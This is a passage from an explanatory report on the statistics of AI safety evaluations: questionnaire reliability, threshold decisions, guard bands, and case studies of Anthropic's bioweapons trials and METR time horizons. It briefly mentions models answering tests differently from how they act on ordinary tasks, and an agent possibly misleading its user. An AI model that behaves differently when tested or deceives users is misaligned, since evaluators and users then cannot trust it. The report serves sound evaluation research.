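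Unreliability still limits what a score can show about one model. If the standard error is 10 points, the test can't support a claim that requires accuracy to within 3 points. This limit is in the units of the score and doesn't depend on which other models the evaluator tests.

### Consistent answers that don't predict behaviour

A high ceiling makes high validity possible but does not guarantee it. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a benchmark with an alpha of 0.95 that may be reliably measuring how much of the test each model saw in training.

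Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, checked three questionnaires designed for people against what models do. They gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, five times each. They then compared the scores with three tasks:

| Questionnaire | Task | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Write reference letters for women and men | How much more often stereotyped words appear for one sex |
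| Racism | Recommend neighbourhoods in ten US cities | How much better-off the areas suggested to white users are than those suggested to Black users |
| Moral values | Give advice on 227 dilemmas | Share of advice that upholds the value in question |

Jung and colleagues define reliability as the share of answers that stay the same after a small change to the question. This share isn't the reliability coefficient, so it can't go into Spearman's formula. Most models kept over three quarters of their answers when the prompt ended in a question mark instead of a colon, and most were about as consistent as 144 human participants when the researchers reworded the questions. Reversing the order of the answer options changed more answers. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

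The questionnaire scores had weak or negative correlations with behaviour. For sexism and racism, the models with the worst behaviour tended to get the best scores. Random error can't explain a reversal, because independent noise shrinks a correlation towards zero without changing its sign. Chance might explain part of it, since only 16 models completed the tasks, and with so few, a correlation has to be above about 0.5 or below about -0.5 to be distinguishable from zero.

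Gemini 2.5 Flash is the clearest case of a model whose test answers differ from its behaviour in ordinary tasks. It scored low on the sexism questionnaire and kept 84% of its answers when the options were in reverse order. But its reference letters had the most stereotyped language of the 16 models, with an average odds ratio of 1.75 (1 would mean no difference between the sexes) and a standard deviation of 0.06 across the five runs. Both results were fairly stable, so more runs would only have confirmed the gap. In the equation X = T + E, a consistent difference between tested and ordinary behaviour is part of T, so reliability coefficients can't detect it.

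Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. That is plausible, but the poor match with behaviour may also come from flaws in how the tasks measure it. The list of supposedly feminine words includes "her" and "him" but not "his", which raises the count in letters about women regardless of their other content. In the housing task, the smallest model showed almost no racial gap, possibly because it had too little information about the neighbourhoods to favour any of them.

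The questionnaires did correlate with one another roughly as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). These correlations are weaker support than they seem, because the questionnaires share a format and tend to provoke guarded answers, so their errors are correlated. *From Prompts to Constructs* notes that models trained to be agreeable may endorse nearly every socially desirable item, which makes the items correlate and raises alpha. The resulting high alpha reflects a style of answering more than the trait the questionnaire is meant to measure.

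### What a fixed wording leaves out

An evaluator who wants a repeatable test can choose one wording and set the temperature to 0. In the earlier example, true differences between models accounted for 0.40 of the variance, wording for 0.35 and luck for 0.25. The table compares three ways of testing the same models.

| Design | Correlation between repeats | Correlation with behaviour across all wordings |
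|---|---|---|
| One wording, one run, normal temperature | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| One wording, temperature 0 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Five wordings, one run each, normal temperature | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The second design's results correlate perfectly between repeats, but the third design predicts much better how the models behave when people phrase requests in their own ways. That correlation is accurate only for the one wording the second design uses, and is misleading as evidence about refusal in general.

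These figures make temperature 0 look better than it is, because they are calculated as if it removed all random variation between runs and changed nothing else. As described earlier, temperature 0 leaves some of that variation and also changes the true score.

Testing a model with only one wording can hide how much the results depend on that wording. *From Prompts to Constructs* describes a study of moral dilemmas that reported human-like preferences in GPT models, such as saving more lives and putting people before animals. Other researchers then found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of those preferences.

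### The attenuation paradox

A more reliable test is not always more valid, although Spearman's formula seems to imply that it is. Past a certain point, making the items of a test agree more closely raises its reliability but lowers its correlation with the trait it measures. Harold Gulliksen found this problem in 1945, and Jane Loevinger brought it to wider attention in a 1954 article, "The attenuation paradox in test theory".

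A refusal test with 20 equally difficult prompts shows the mechanism. The example assumes that strictness follows a bell curve across models and that half the models refuse any given prompt. The rows differ only in the correlation between prompts.

| Correlation between any two prompts | Reliability of the total | Correlation with strictness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
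| 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

In the last row, every model refuses either all 20 prompts or none, so 19 of the prompts are redundant. The test separates the strict half of the models from the lenient half perfectly every time, but it can't distinguish a slightly strict model from a very strict one. The ceiling still holds, since no correlation in the table exceeds the square root of the reliability, but a higher ceiling doesn't guarantee a higher correlation.

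Frederic Lord replied the same year in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"* (Lord, 1954), objecting that the ordinary correlation is the wrong measure here because it assumes a straight line. When prompts agree closely, scores bunch at the top and bottom, so they follow an S-shaped curve as strictness rises. With a coefficient that allows for curves, the paradox occurs over a smaller range. It remains in the last row of the table, where only two scores are possible. Lord also thought it easy to overestimate how often the paradox occurs in real achievement and aptitude tests.

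Other psychometricians paid less attention to the paradox. According to *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, Gulliksen left it out of his 1950 textbook because he considered the standard theory useful anyway, and later textbooks also left it out. Loevinger thought this omission was perhaps the most paradoxical part of the affair.

The remedy is to vary the difficulty of the items. If the 20 prompts ranged from requests that nearly every model refuses to requests that few refuse, even perfectly consistent prompts would sort the models into 21 levels. This matters for the short tests of highly discriminating items described in the previous section, because a set of such items with the same difficulty nearly reproduces the last row of the table.

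Evaluators can get a similar result by discarding items that don't fit with the rest. For example, a test of models' overall strictness on fraud and weapons might have ten prompts on each subject. If two prompts correlate across models at 0.4 when they share a subject and at 0.1 when they don't, alpha is 0.86 and the total score correlates at 0.94 with overall strictness. Replacing the weapons prompts with ten more fraud prompts would raise alpha to 0.93 but lower the correlation with overall strictness to 0.76, because the new test measures only fraud refusals.

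### Validity without reliability

In "Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?" (1994), the education researcher Pamela Moss discussed assessments such as portfolios of a student's work. Usually, several readers score each piece separately, and assessors check that the scores agree. Moss described an alternative in which readers who know the context study the whole portfolio, interpret each part in light of the others, and argue until they reach a conclusion they can defend. Under this approach, disagreement between readers is a reason to look harder at the evidence, and a low agreement coefficient doesn't by itself discredit the conclusion.

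In *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?* (1994), the psychometrician Robert Mislevy argued that whether validity requires reliability depends on what reliability means. If it means only coefficients such as KR-20 or correlations between raters, validity is possible without it, because these indices suit some problems and not others. If it means that the evidence is credible enough for the conclusion drawn from it, validity is impossible without it.

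Mislevy's distinction fits the two kinds of safety evaluation well. When an agent breaks into a simulated server once in ten attempts, a careful reading of the log can establish that the model can do it. That conclusion has no reliability coefficient and doesn't need one. The evidence is credible if the log is complete and the agent didn't get the answer some other way.

Claims about motive are harder to assess. Three experts might read a long transcript, disagree at first about whether the agent deliberately misled its user, and agree after a day's discussion that it did. Their final verdict could be sound even though their separate first impressions had a low agreement coefficient. But they might also have agreed because one of them was more confident or more senior. The evaluator can check this by giving the transcript to a second panel that hasn't heard the first panel's arguments. If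 the second panel reaches the opposite verdict, the first panel's unanimity was weak evidence about the agent.

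## What goes wrong when a noisy score is compared with a fixed threshold?

When a model's true score is close to a threshold, chance can put its measured score on either side. If the true score is exactly at the threshold, the measured score is equally likely to fall above or below it. An evaluator can reduce the risk of missing a dangerous model by acting on scores somewhat below the threshold, but will then restrict more harmless ones.

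AI developers most often express acceptable risk through capability thresholds, which require certain safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of capability, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). In a hypothetical example, a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that can complete at least 50% of a class of hacking tasks. It tests each model once on 100 independent tasks, so the score of a model near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

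### Distance from the threshold

If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that a model's score reaches the cutoff is

P(score ≥ cutoff) = Φ((true score − cutoff) / standard error)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A model with a true score of 45% is one standard error below the cutoff, so the chance is Φ(−1), or 16%.

| True score | Distance in standard errors | Chance of reaching 50% |
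|---|---|---|
| 40% | −2 | 2% |
| 45% | −1 | 16% |
| 48% | −0.4 | 34% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 55% | 1 | 84% |
| 60% | 2 | 98% |

Jiang and Yang (2026) derive the general result in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, which is about industrial processes rather than AI. A factory measures a few dozen parts, calculates an index of how well the process stays within its specifications, and approves the process if the index reaches a fixed minimum, often 1.33. If the true index equals the minimum, the chance of approval approaches 50% as the sample grows. A larger sample only narrows the range of true values for which the decision is uncertain, and halving that range takes four times as many measurements. With 32 parts, the factory makes the wrong decision more than 30% of the time when the true index is within 0.05 of the minimum. The proof applies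 to any estimate whose error follows a bell curve and shrinks at this rate, including the hacking score.

Most of the factory decisions were stable when Jiang and Yang resampled the measurements for 880 dimensions of manufactured parts, 5,000 times each. The decision almost never changed for at least half of the dimensions, but it changed in more than a fifth of the resamples for about 8% of them. Safety thresholds may produce a larger share of close calls. If successive models improve steadily, their scores pass through the range where the decision is uncertain, although a jump from 20% to 80% between one model and the next would skip that range.

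If an evaluator knows only a model's observed score and its standard error, the chance that the true score is above the threshold is Φ((observed score − threshold) / standard error). *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) uses a version of this formula for factories. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a worked example in which an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below a threshold of 0.25. The example gives no standard error, which is essential because the chance that the true score is above the threshold would be almost zero with a standard error of 0.02 but 24% with one of 0.10.

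### Any test or every test

Now suppose the developer uses five hacking tests with independent errors, each with a 50% cutoff and a 5-point standard error. The table shows how often each rule triggers safeguards for a model with the same true score on all five tests.

| Rule | True score 45% | True score 50% | True score 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test only | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| Any of the five reaches 50% | 58% | 97% | over 99.9% |
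| At least three reach 50% | 3% | 50% | 97% |
| All five reach 50% | 0.01% | 3% | 42% |
| The average reaches 50% | 1% | 50% | 99% |

If any one of five tests can trigger action, a model at 45% has a 58% chance of a false alarm (1 − 0.84⁵). Requiring all five to cross the threshold almost eliminates false alarms, but a model at 55% then goes without safeguards 58% of the time. Averaging the five scores works best here because it cuts the standard error to 2.2 points.

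Averaging is a bad idea if the tests cover different dangers. A model that can help build a biological weapon is dangerous even if it is poor at hacking, so a high score on either test should be enough to raise concern. The developer can limit false alarms by raising every cutoff to 54.1%, which brings the false-alarm rate for a model at 45% on all five tests back to 16%. But a model at 55% on one test would then cross that test's cutoff only 57% of the time, down from 84%.

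These figures also hold only if the errors are independent. If the five tests shared all their error, perhaps because of one biased judge, either all of them would cross the threshold or none would, so the false alarm rate would stay at 16%.

A rule that a model is dangerous if it succeeds "at least once" has the same problem with runs instead of tests, because the result depends on how many runs the evaluator does. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, argued against such thresholds in an example protocol from 2024. It warned that their high variance causes misclassifications and lets people rerun a test until they get the result they want. For tasks such as building a bioweapon, where one success among many attempts matters, METR tentatively suggested giving the agent about ten times the resources and letting it decide how to divide them between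 attempts.

### Retesting until the score is right

A developer who gets an unwelcome score may suspect a bug and repeat the test. That can be reasonable, but repeating the test only after unwelcome scores makes it more likely that the model will end up below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% and a model's true score is 55%. The model has a 16% chance of scoring below the threshold on one test. If the developer retests with fresh tasks each time the model scores above it, up to five tests in all, and keeps the first score below it, the chance rises to 58%. If the developer ran all five tests and averaged the scores, the chance would be about 1%.

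Under METR's protocol, a developer whose safety argument requires 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold can run all the tasks again if the 95% interval includes the threshold. The developer either repeats this until the whole interval is below the threshold, correcting for stopping early, or treats the model as above the threshold. The correction is needed because each look at the results is another chance for the interval to fall below the threshold by luck. For a model exactly at the threshold, one 95% interval falls entirely below it 2.5% of the time. With five looks at accumulating results, the chance that at least one interval does is about 7%. Using 99% intervals for all five looks would keep the total at or below 2.5%.

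Repeating the same tasks doesn't reduce the error from the choice of tasks, so the interval for a model near the threshold may never be low enough to place the model below it. In that case, the rule is to treat the model as above the threshold.

Evaluators following the protocol also read the records of failed runs to look for faulty tasks or tools. Correcting only failures raises the score, but that is appropriate when evaluators are worried that a broken tool has made a dangerous model look weak. A developer that reviewed only the successes would lower the score.

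### Choosing the best-looking checkpoint

Developers can also get a misleadingly low score without repeating any test. Training produces a series of saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, and a developer might release the one that looks safest. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true score of 52% and independent errors. The lowest score will average about 44%, and there is a 99% chance that at least one will be below the cutoff.

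The checkpoints would normally attempt the same tasks, so some of the error would affect them all equally and not change which one is chosen. If half the error variance were shared, the lowest score would average about 47%, still well below the true 52%.

The chosen checkpoint will probably score higher on a second test because its first score was partly luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When the true scores also vary and both they and the errors follow bell curves, the best estimate of one checkpoint's true score is

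group average + reliability × (observed score − group average)

If the group average is 52% and the true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, equal to the standard error, the reliability is 0.5. A checkpoint that scored 40% then has an expected true score of 46%. It is still the best choice in the group, but the developer should report only its score on a fresh test, as with the prompt wording that appeared to be the worst.

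Regression to the mean can also make a useless fix look effective. Suppose the developer retrains a checkpoint that scored 60%. Its next score will be 56% on average even if the retraining did nothing. Retesting similar checkpoints without retraining them would show how much of the drop to expect from luck.

The formula is risky when a new model is compared with its predecessors. If earlier models averaged 40% and a new one scores 50%, the rise may be partly luck, but a new training method could also have caused a real increase. Pulling the estimate towards the old models' average would then hide that increase.

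### Guard bands

Engineers who measure physical products have formal rules for uncertain results. JCGM (2012), an international committee that publishes guides on measurement, calls comparing a measurement directly with a limit "simple acceptance". Under this rule, the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50% near the limit. The alternative is to leave a margin, called a guard band, between the limit and the point where the decision changes.

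The direction of the guard band depends on which mistake the evaluator wants to avoid. In guarded acceptance, a product passes only if its measured value is inside the limit by a margin. A common margin is two standard errors, which limits the chance that an accepted product is outside the limit to at most 2.3%. In guarded rejection, the evaluator acts only if the measurement is clearly over the limit. In JCGM's example, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard error of 2%, so police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more.

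The hacking threshold can have a guard band on either side. A one-sided 95% rule that favours caution lowers the action point by 1.645 standard errors, from 50% to 41.8%, while one that favours the developer raises it to 58.2%.

| True score | Act at 41.8% | Act at 50% | Act at 58.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 45% | 74% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 55% | 99.6% | 84% | 26% |
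| 60% | over 99.9% | 98% | 64% |

The cautious rule catches 95% of models exactly at the threshold, but it also restricts a model with a true score of 40% more than a third of the time. With a more precise test that had a standard error of 2 points, the action point would be 46.7%, and the rule would almost never restrict a model with a true score of 40%.

The two rules also give developers opposite incentives. Under the cautious rule, a developer benefits from a more precise test because the guard band shrinks. If action requires clear proof of danger, a noisier test helps the developer, because doubling the standard error to 10 points would raise the score needed to trigger action from 58.2% to 66.4%.

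Jiang and Yang calculate the equivalent margin for a factory with 32 measurements. The required index would have to rise from 1.33 to 1.62 to limit the chance of approving a process exactly at the minimum to 5%. They use this to illustrate how much risk the ordinary rule hides, and don't recommend that every factory adopt the higher requirement.

The European Union's Code of Practice also asks developers for safety margins that allow for uncertainty and for safeguards that fail, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes. A margin will be too small if the developer underestimates the standard error. For example, if the developer calculates a standard error of 5 points from the items alone, but wording and grading raise it to 8, the action point of 41.8% will catch 85% of models at the threshold instead of 95%.

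### What each mistake costs

The size of the guard band should depend on the costs of the two mistakes. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, the developer should act when the chance that the true score is above the threshold exceeds

cost of a needless restriction / (cost of a needless restriction + cost of a missed danger)

| A missed danger is | Act if the chance exceeds | Action point |
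|---|---|---|
| as bad as a needless restriction | 50% | 50.0% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% | 43.6% |
| 19 times as bad | 5% | 41.8% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% | 38.4% |

A 95% rule therefore treats a missed danger as 19 times as bad as a needless restriction, whether or not anyone chose that ratio. JCGM regards the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that statistics can't settle. Similarly, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that when thresholds trigger outside audits, people differ in how many unnecessary audits they would accept to avoid missing a dangerous system.

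The table treats every missed danger as equally bad, but a model at 51% is barely more capable than one at 49%. METR notes that if a model scores below a threshold by luck, its true capability is probably only just above it. METR therefore sees little benefit in raising the confidence level from 95% to 99%, and thinks the main doubt is whether the threshold is in the right place. Suppose the score at which hacking skill becomes dangerous is uncertain by about 10 points. Combining that with a 5-point standard error gives a total uncertainty of 11.2 points (√(10² + 5²)). Halving the standard error would reduce the total only to 10.3.

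### No evidence of danger, or evidence of safety?

Finding no significant evidence that a model is above a threshold does not show that it is below the threshold, because the two claims need different tests. A significance test starts from an assumption and rejects it only if the results would be unlikely under it. To show that a model is above 50%, the evaluator assumes that its true score is at most 50% and looks for a surprisingly high result. Showing that it is below 50% requires a surprisingly low result under the assumption that the true score is at least 50%.

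| Claim, at the 5% level | Successes needed in 10 tasks | Successes needed in 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The model is above the threshold | 9 or more | 59 or more |
| The model is below the threshold | 1 or fewer | 41 or fewer |

A developer that ran ten tasks could truthfully report no significant evidence of danger after eight successes. A model with a true score of 65% would produce no significant evidence 91% of the time. Running fewer tasks makes significant evidence harder to find, so a significance test is unsuitable for a developer who wants to claim that a model is safe. It suits a regulator who has to prove that a developer broke a rule.

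If the developer has to show that the model is below the threshold, a small test makes this harder. With ten tasks, a model with a true score of only 20% would pass, by succeeding at one task or none, just 38% of the time. With 100 tasks, it would almost certainly pass.

If a model succeeds on between 42 and 58 of 100 tasks, the evaluator can't establish whether its true success rate is above or below the threshold. A framework needs to specify in advance how to treat such a result, because it counts against whoever has the burden of proof. METR's protocol places that burden on the developer.

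Developers also make comparative claims, such as that a new model adds little risk compared with an existing one. For these, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* lists non-inferiority testing, which medical researchers use to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one. The evaluator first chooses the largest acceptable increase, say 3 points on the hacking test. If the new model scores 1 point higher with a standard error of 1 point, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the increase is 2.6 points, and the model passes. With a standard error of 2 points, the upper limit is 4.3 points and the model fails, even though the increase is not statistically significant.

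The reference model has to stay fixed. If each new model only has to score within 3 points of the previous one, ten generations could add 30 points without any model failing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that shifting baselines can this way let total risk rise unnoticed.

### Numerical cutoffs or expert judgement

Most developers describe their thresholds in words rather than numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only one of Anthropic's capability thresholds at the time, the one for the speed of AI progress, had a quantitative definition, and that the company didn't say how it would measure that speed. The review argues that thresholds should correspond to the tests a developer runs.

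Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* for common numerical thresholds that outsiders can check. They compare OpenAI's cyber threshold, which describes what a model can do, such as automating an attack from start to finish, with Google DeepMind's, which refers to the additional harm expected. The same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. If outsiders can't compare or audit thresholds, a company can loosen its own while claiming to be as safe as its competitors, which puts pressure on them to do the same.

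Their attempt to calculate such numbers also shows how difficult it is. For cyber risk, they multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, then compare the totals with and without AI. They estimate existing harm at $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The other inputs, including the effect of AI on attackers, are their own illustrative assumptions. For biological risk, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any number. A threshold derived from inputs like these could be far more uncertain than the test score a developer compares with it.

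Anthropic (2026), in a post on the third version of its safety policy, wrote that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing wasn't strong evidence of high risk either. A larger laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. A more precise score on the quick tests wouldn't have resolved the ambiguity, because it was unclear what passing them implied about risk.

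Experts can weigh several kinds of evidence that don't fit on one scale. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes comparisons with other models, tests of the specific skills whose lack holds attackers back, and simulated attacks. If a model did well on a benchmark but repeatedly failed at the one step that matters, an expert could recognise that the overall score was misleading.

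Expert judgement has errors too, and usually nobody measures them. The experts may work for a company that wants to release the model, and without a fixed rule they can demand stronger evidence when a result is inconvenient. Numerical thresholds are most useful for deciding when something must happen, such as a fuller investigation or temporary safeguards, because a developer can't easily reinterpret them afterwards, but experts are better placed to decide what the results mean. If experts can add safeguards but can't waive those that a score has triggered, the developer can't use their judgement to escape the rule. This makes false alarms more common because either the score or the experts can trigger action, just as any one of five tests could.

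### Safety buffers and early warnings

Developers may need less precise scores if they act well before a model becomes dangerous. METR intended its protocol as a conservative early warning and recommended setting thresholds very low. If a model crossed one, METR recommended pausing and running better tests instead of taking expensive measures against a danger that might not exist. The EU Code's safety chapter, as it appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, similarly provides for lighter tests at set points in a model's life, such as after a certain amount of time or computing power, and their results can lead to a full assessment.

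This approach works well for models far below the threshold. If a model completes 10% of the hacking tasks and the early warning is set at 30%, a standard error of 5 points doesn't matter. Mistakes at the early warning are also less serious, since a false alarm leads only to more testing.

The buffer has to cover growth between tests as well as measurement error. Suppose scores rise by 3 points a month and the developer tests every four months. A model that scores just below the early warning could gain 12 points before the next test. If the threshold is 50%, subtracting those 12 points and another 8.2 for measurement error puts the early warning at about 30%.

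Tests can also be slow to detect a crossing. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model a set of tests that gives only a lower bound on danger, because a model can have abilities that no test has revealed. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of missing a crossing is

e^(−k × d)

where d is how far the model has passed the threshold and k is the sensitivity of the tests. With k at 0.5, the tests miss 61% of models that are one unit past the threshold and 8% of those that are five units past it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests close to current abilities and tests for more severe dangers, so that evaluators can follow progress without being far behind when a serious threshold is crossed.

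A buffer also stops being useful once every new model passes the early-warning test, because the test no longer separates models that need safeguards from those that don't. The quick biology tests reached that point for Anthropic. A developer can then apply safeguards to every new model, which makes a precise score unnecessary but may restrict some models needlessly. Alternatively, it can run a harder test close to the real threshold, where the standard error matters again.

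## How have developers and evaluators handled uncertain results?

When safety test results have been unclear, developers and evaluators have mostly relied on other evidence or added safeguards as a precaution. The causes have included small groups of participants, very rare successes and disputable scoring rules. Published results often lack the details needed to calculate the uncertainty.

### A bioweapons planning trial

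In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. The model's *System Card* (2025) describes one of the tests behind this decision. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

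| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of at least 5, or a gain of at least 80 percentage points, would mean significant additional risk. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that five times the internet group's 25% would be 125%. A gain of 80 points would have required a score of 105%. If the scale stops at 100%, both scores were impossible, and only the limit of 2.8 could have affected the decision. Ho and Berg also criticise Anthropic for not explaining where its limits came from.

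If the errors in the two averages are independent, the standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is approximately

√((SE_Claude / mean_Claude)² + (SE_internet / mean_internet)²)

In its account of the trial, Anthropic doesn't explain what "±" means, so the uncertainty depends on how the reader interprets the symbol. The table assumes nine people per group. The last column also assumes that, before the trial, all ratios were equally likely on a logarithmic scale.

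| If ±13 is | Standard error of each average | 95% interval for the ratio | Chance that the true ratio exceeds 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the standard deviation between people | 4.3 points | 1.8–3.6 | 29% |
| a 95% margin around the average | 6.6 points | 1.4–4.4 | 36% |
| the standard error of the average | 13 points | 0.8–7.6 | 43% |

The last row is unlikely. With nine people, a standard error of 13 points means a standard deviation of 39 points. For scores averaging 25% to vary that much, nearly everyone would have had to score close to 0% or 100%.

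All three intervals include 2.8, mainly because the internet group's average is low and uncertain. If one of its nine members had scored 23 points lower, the ratio would have crossed the limit. Under the first interpretation, doubling the internet group would narrow the interval to 1.9–3.3, while doubling the Opus group would barely change it.

These intervals don't account for any consistent strictness or leniency in Deloitte's grading. Anthropic published no measure of agreement between graders for the trial, but it warned of "low scoring reliability" in another test in the same card, a set of 33 bioweapons questions that experts graded by hand.

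### Why Anthropic could not rule out the danger

The ratio of 2.53 was under Anthropic's limit, but the company decided it was too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. It did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold, and it called the safeguards precautionary and provisional. Even on the most favourable of the three interpretations, the chance of being over the limit was 29%. Acting on that chance makes sense if missing a danger is at least two and a half times as bad as restricting a model needlessly.

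Besides the trial, the evidence included questioning of the model by outside experts, who found substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon. On two virology tasks, the model scored 0.83 and 0.72. Anthropic counted scores above 0.80 as a sign that a model needed ASL-3 and scores between 0.50 and 0.80 as a reason for more testing. Both of the model's scores were based on its best result in five attempts, so they were higher than its average.

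Anthropic also gave its decision-makers the scores from every saved version of the model it had tested. This avoids the bias from picking the safest-looking version. The highest scores will tend to exaggerate the danger, but that is a reasonable error for a precautionary decision.

Ho and Berg thought the tests gave no strong evidence that a language model could enable an amateur to build a bioweapon. They still considered the precaution largely justified because the tests couldn't rule out the danger.

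Claude Sonnet 4 remained at the lower safety level. If "±" is the standard deviation between people, the interval is 1.2–2.5 and the trial supports that decision. If it is a 95% margin, the interval is about 0.9–3.0, which includes the limit. Anthropic also noted that the trial had used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4, a difference that no interval around the result would account for.

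### A null result in the laboratory

Writing a plan is different from carrying it out in a laboratory. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a laboratory pilot that found no benefit from Claude, but its eight participants were far too few to settle whether Claude helps with laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading LLMs. Participants worked for eight weeks on five tasks that together model the steps of producing a virus. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four of 77 people with LLMs did (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without them (6.6%).

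The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with LLMs cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and the much lower actual rates left the trial with little statistical power. If LLMs had raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the improvement. An 80% chance would have required roughly 310 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

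The trial is more informative about the completion rate than about the ratio. The Wilson interval for four successes in 77 is 2% to 13%, so most novices like these would probably fail even with an LLM. However, a low completion rate is less reassuring if many people try.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that LLMs make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit. For the whole sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The earlier interval for the whole sequence also had an upper limit of 2.62, but this is a coincidence. The model's intervals are narrower partly because it assumes that results on one task are informative about the others.

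The results on partial progress are in the same direction. In the LLM group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group (p = 0.059). The LLM group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people appear at each step and nobody can reach a late step without completing the earlier ones.

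A larger trial of the same design would leave other questions open. Participants had four hours of training in using LLMs, and 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. The models dated from mid-2025, and the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Readers can fairly conclude that these models didn't make virus production easy for novices, but not that the models gave no help or that newer ones would give as little help.

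### METR's time horizon

METR measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, using the time a skilled person needs as the measure of length. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it explains that it runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

P(success) = σ(b(log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped function from the first section. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the time horizon. To calculate a 95% interval, METR repeatedly draws new sets of tasks from the ones it has and refits the curve.

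METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval is wide because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the model. When METR expanded its suite in January 2026, 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. A strong model completes nearly all the short tasks, so they provide little information about the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

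Suppose the suite has ten very long tasks and a model completes five of them. If METR redraws those ten tasks at random, about 98% of the draws will contain two to eight successes. With two successes, the curve crosses 50% well before the longest tasks, but with eight it may cross only beyond them, where METR has no data. The upper end of the interval is therefore partly an extrapolation, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

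More runs per task would reduce the uncertainty very little. METR reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks had an average success rate of 50%, then by Miller's formula, 92% of the error variance with six runs per task would come from the choice of tasks.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. The table shows how wide METR's intervals have been for several models. The intervals come from different versions of the task suite, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

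| Model | Estimate | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 hours | 1.25–5.8 hours | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 1.8–20.4 hours | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | 6 |

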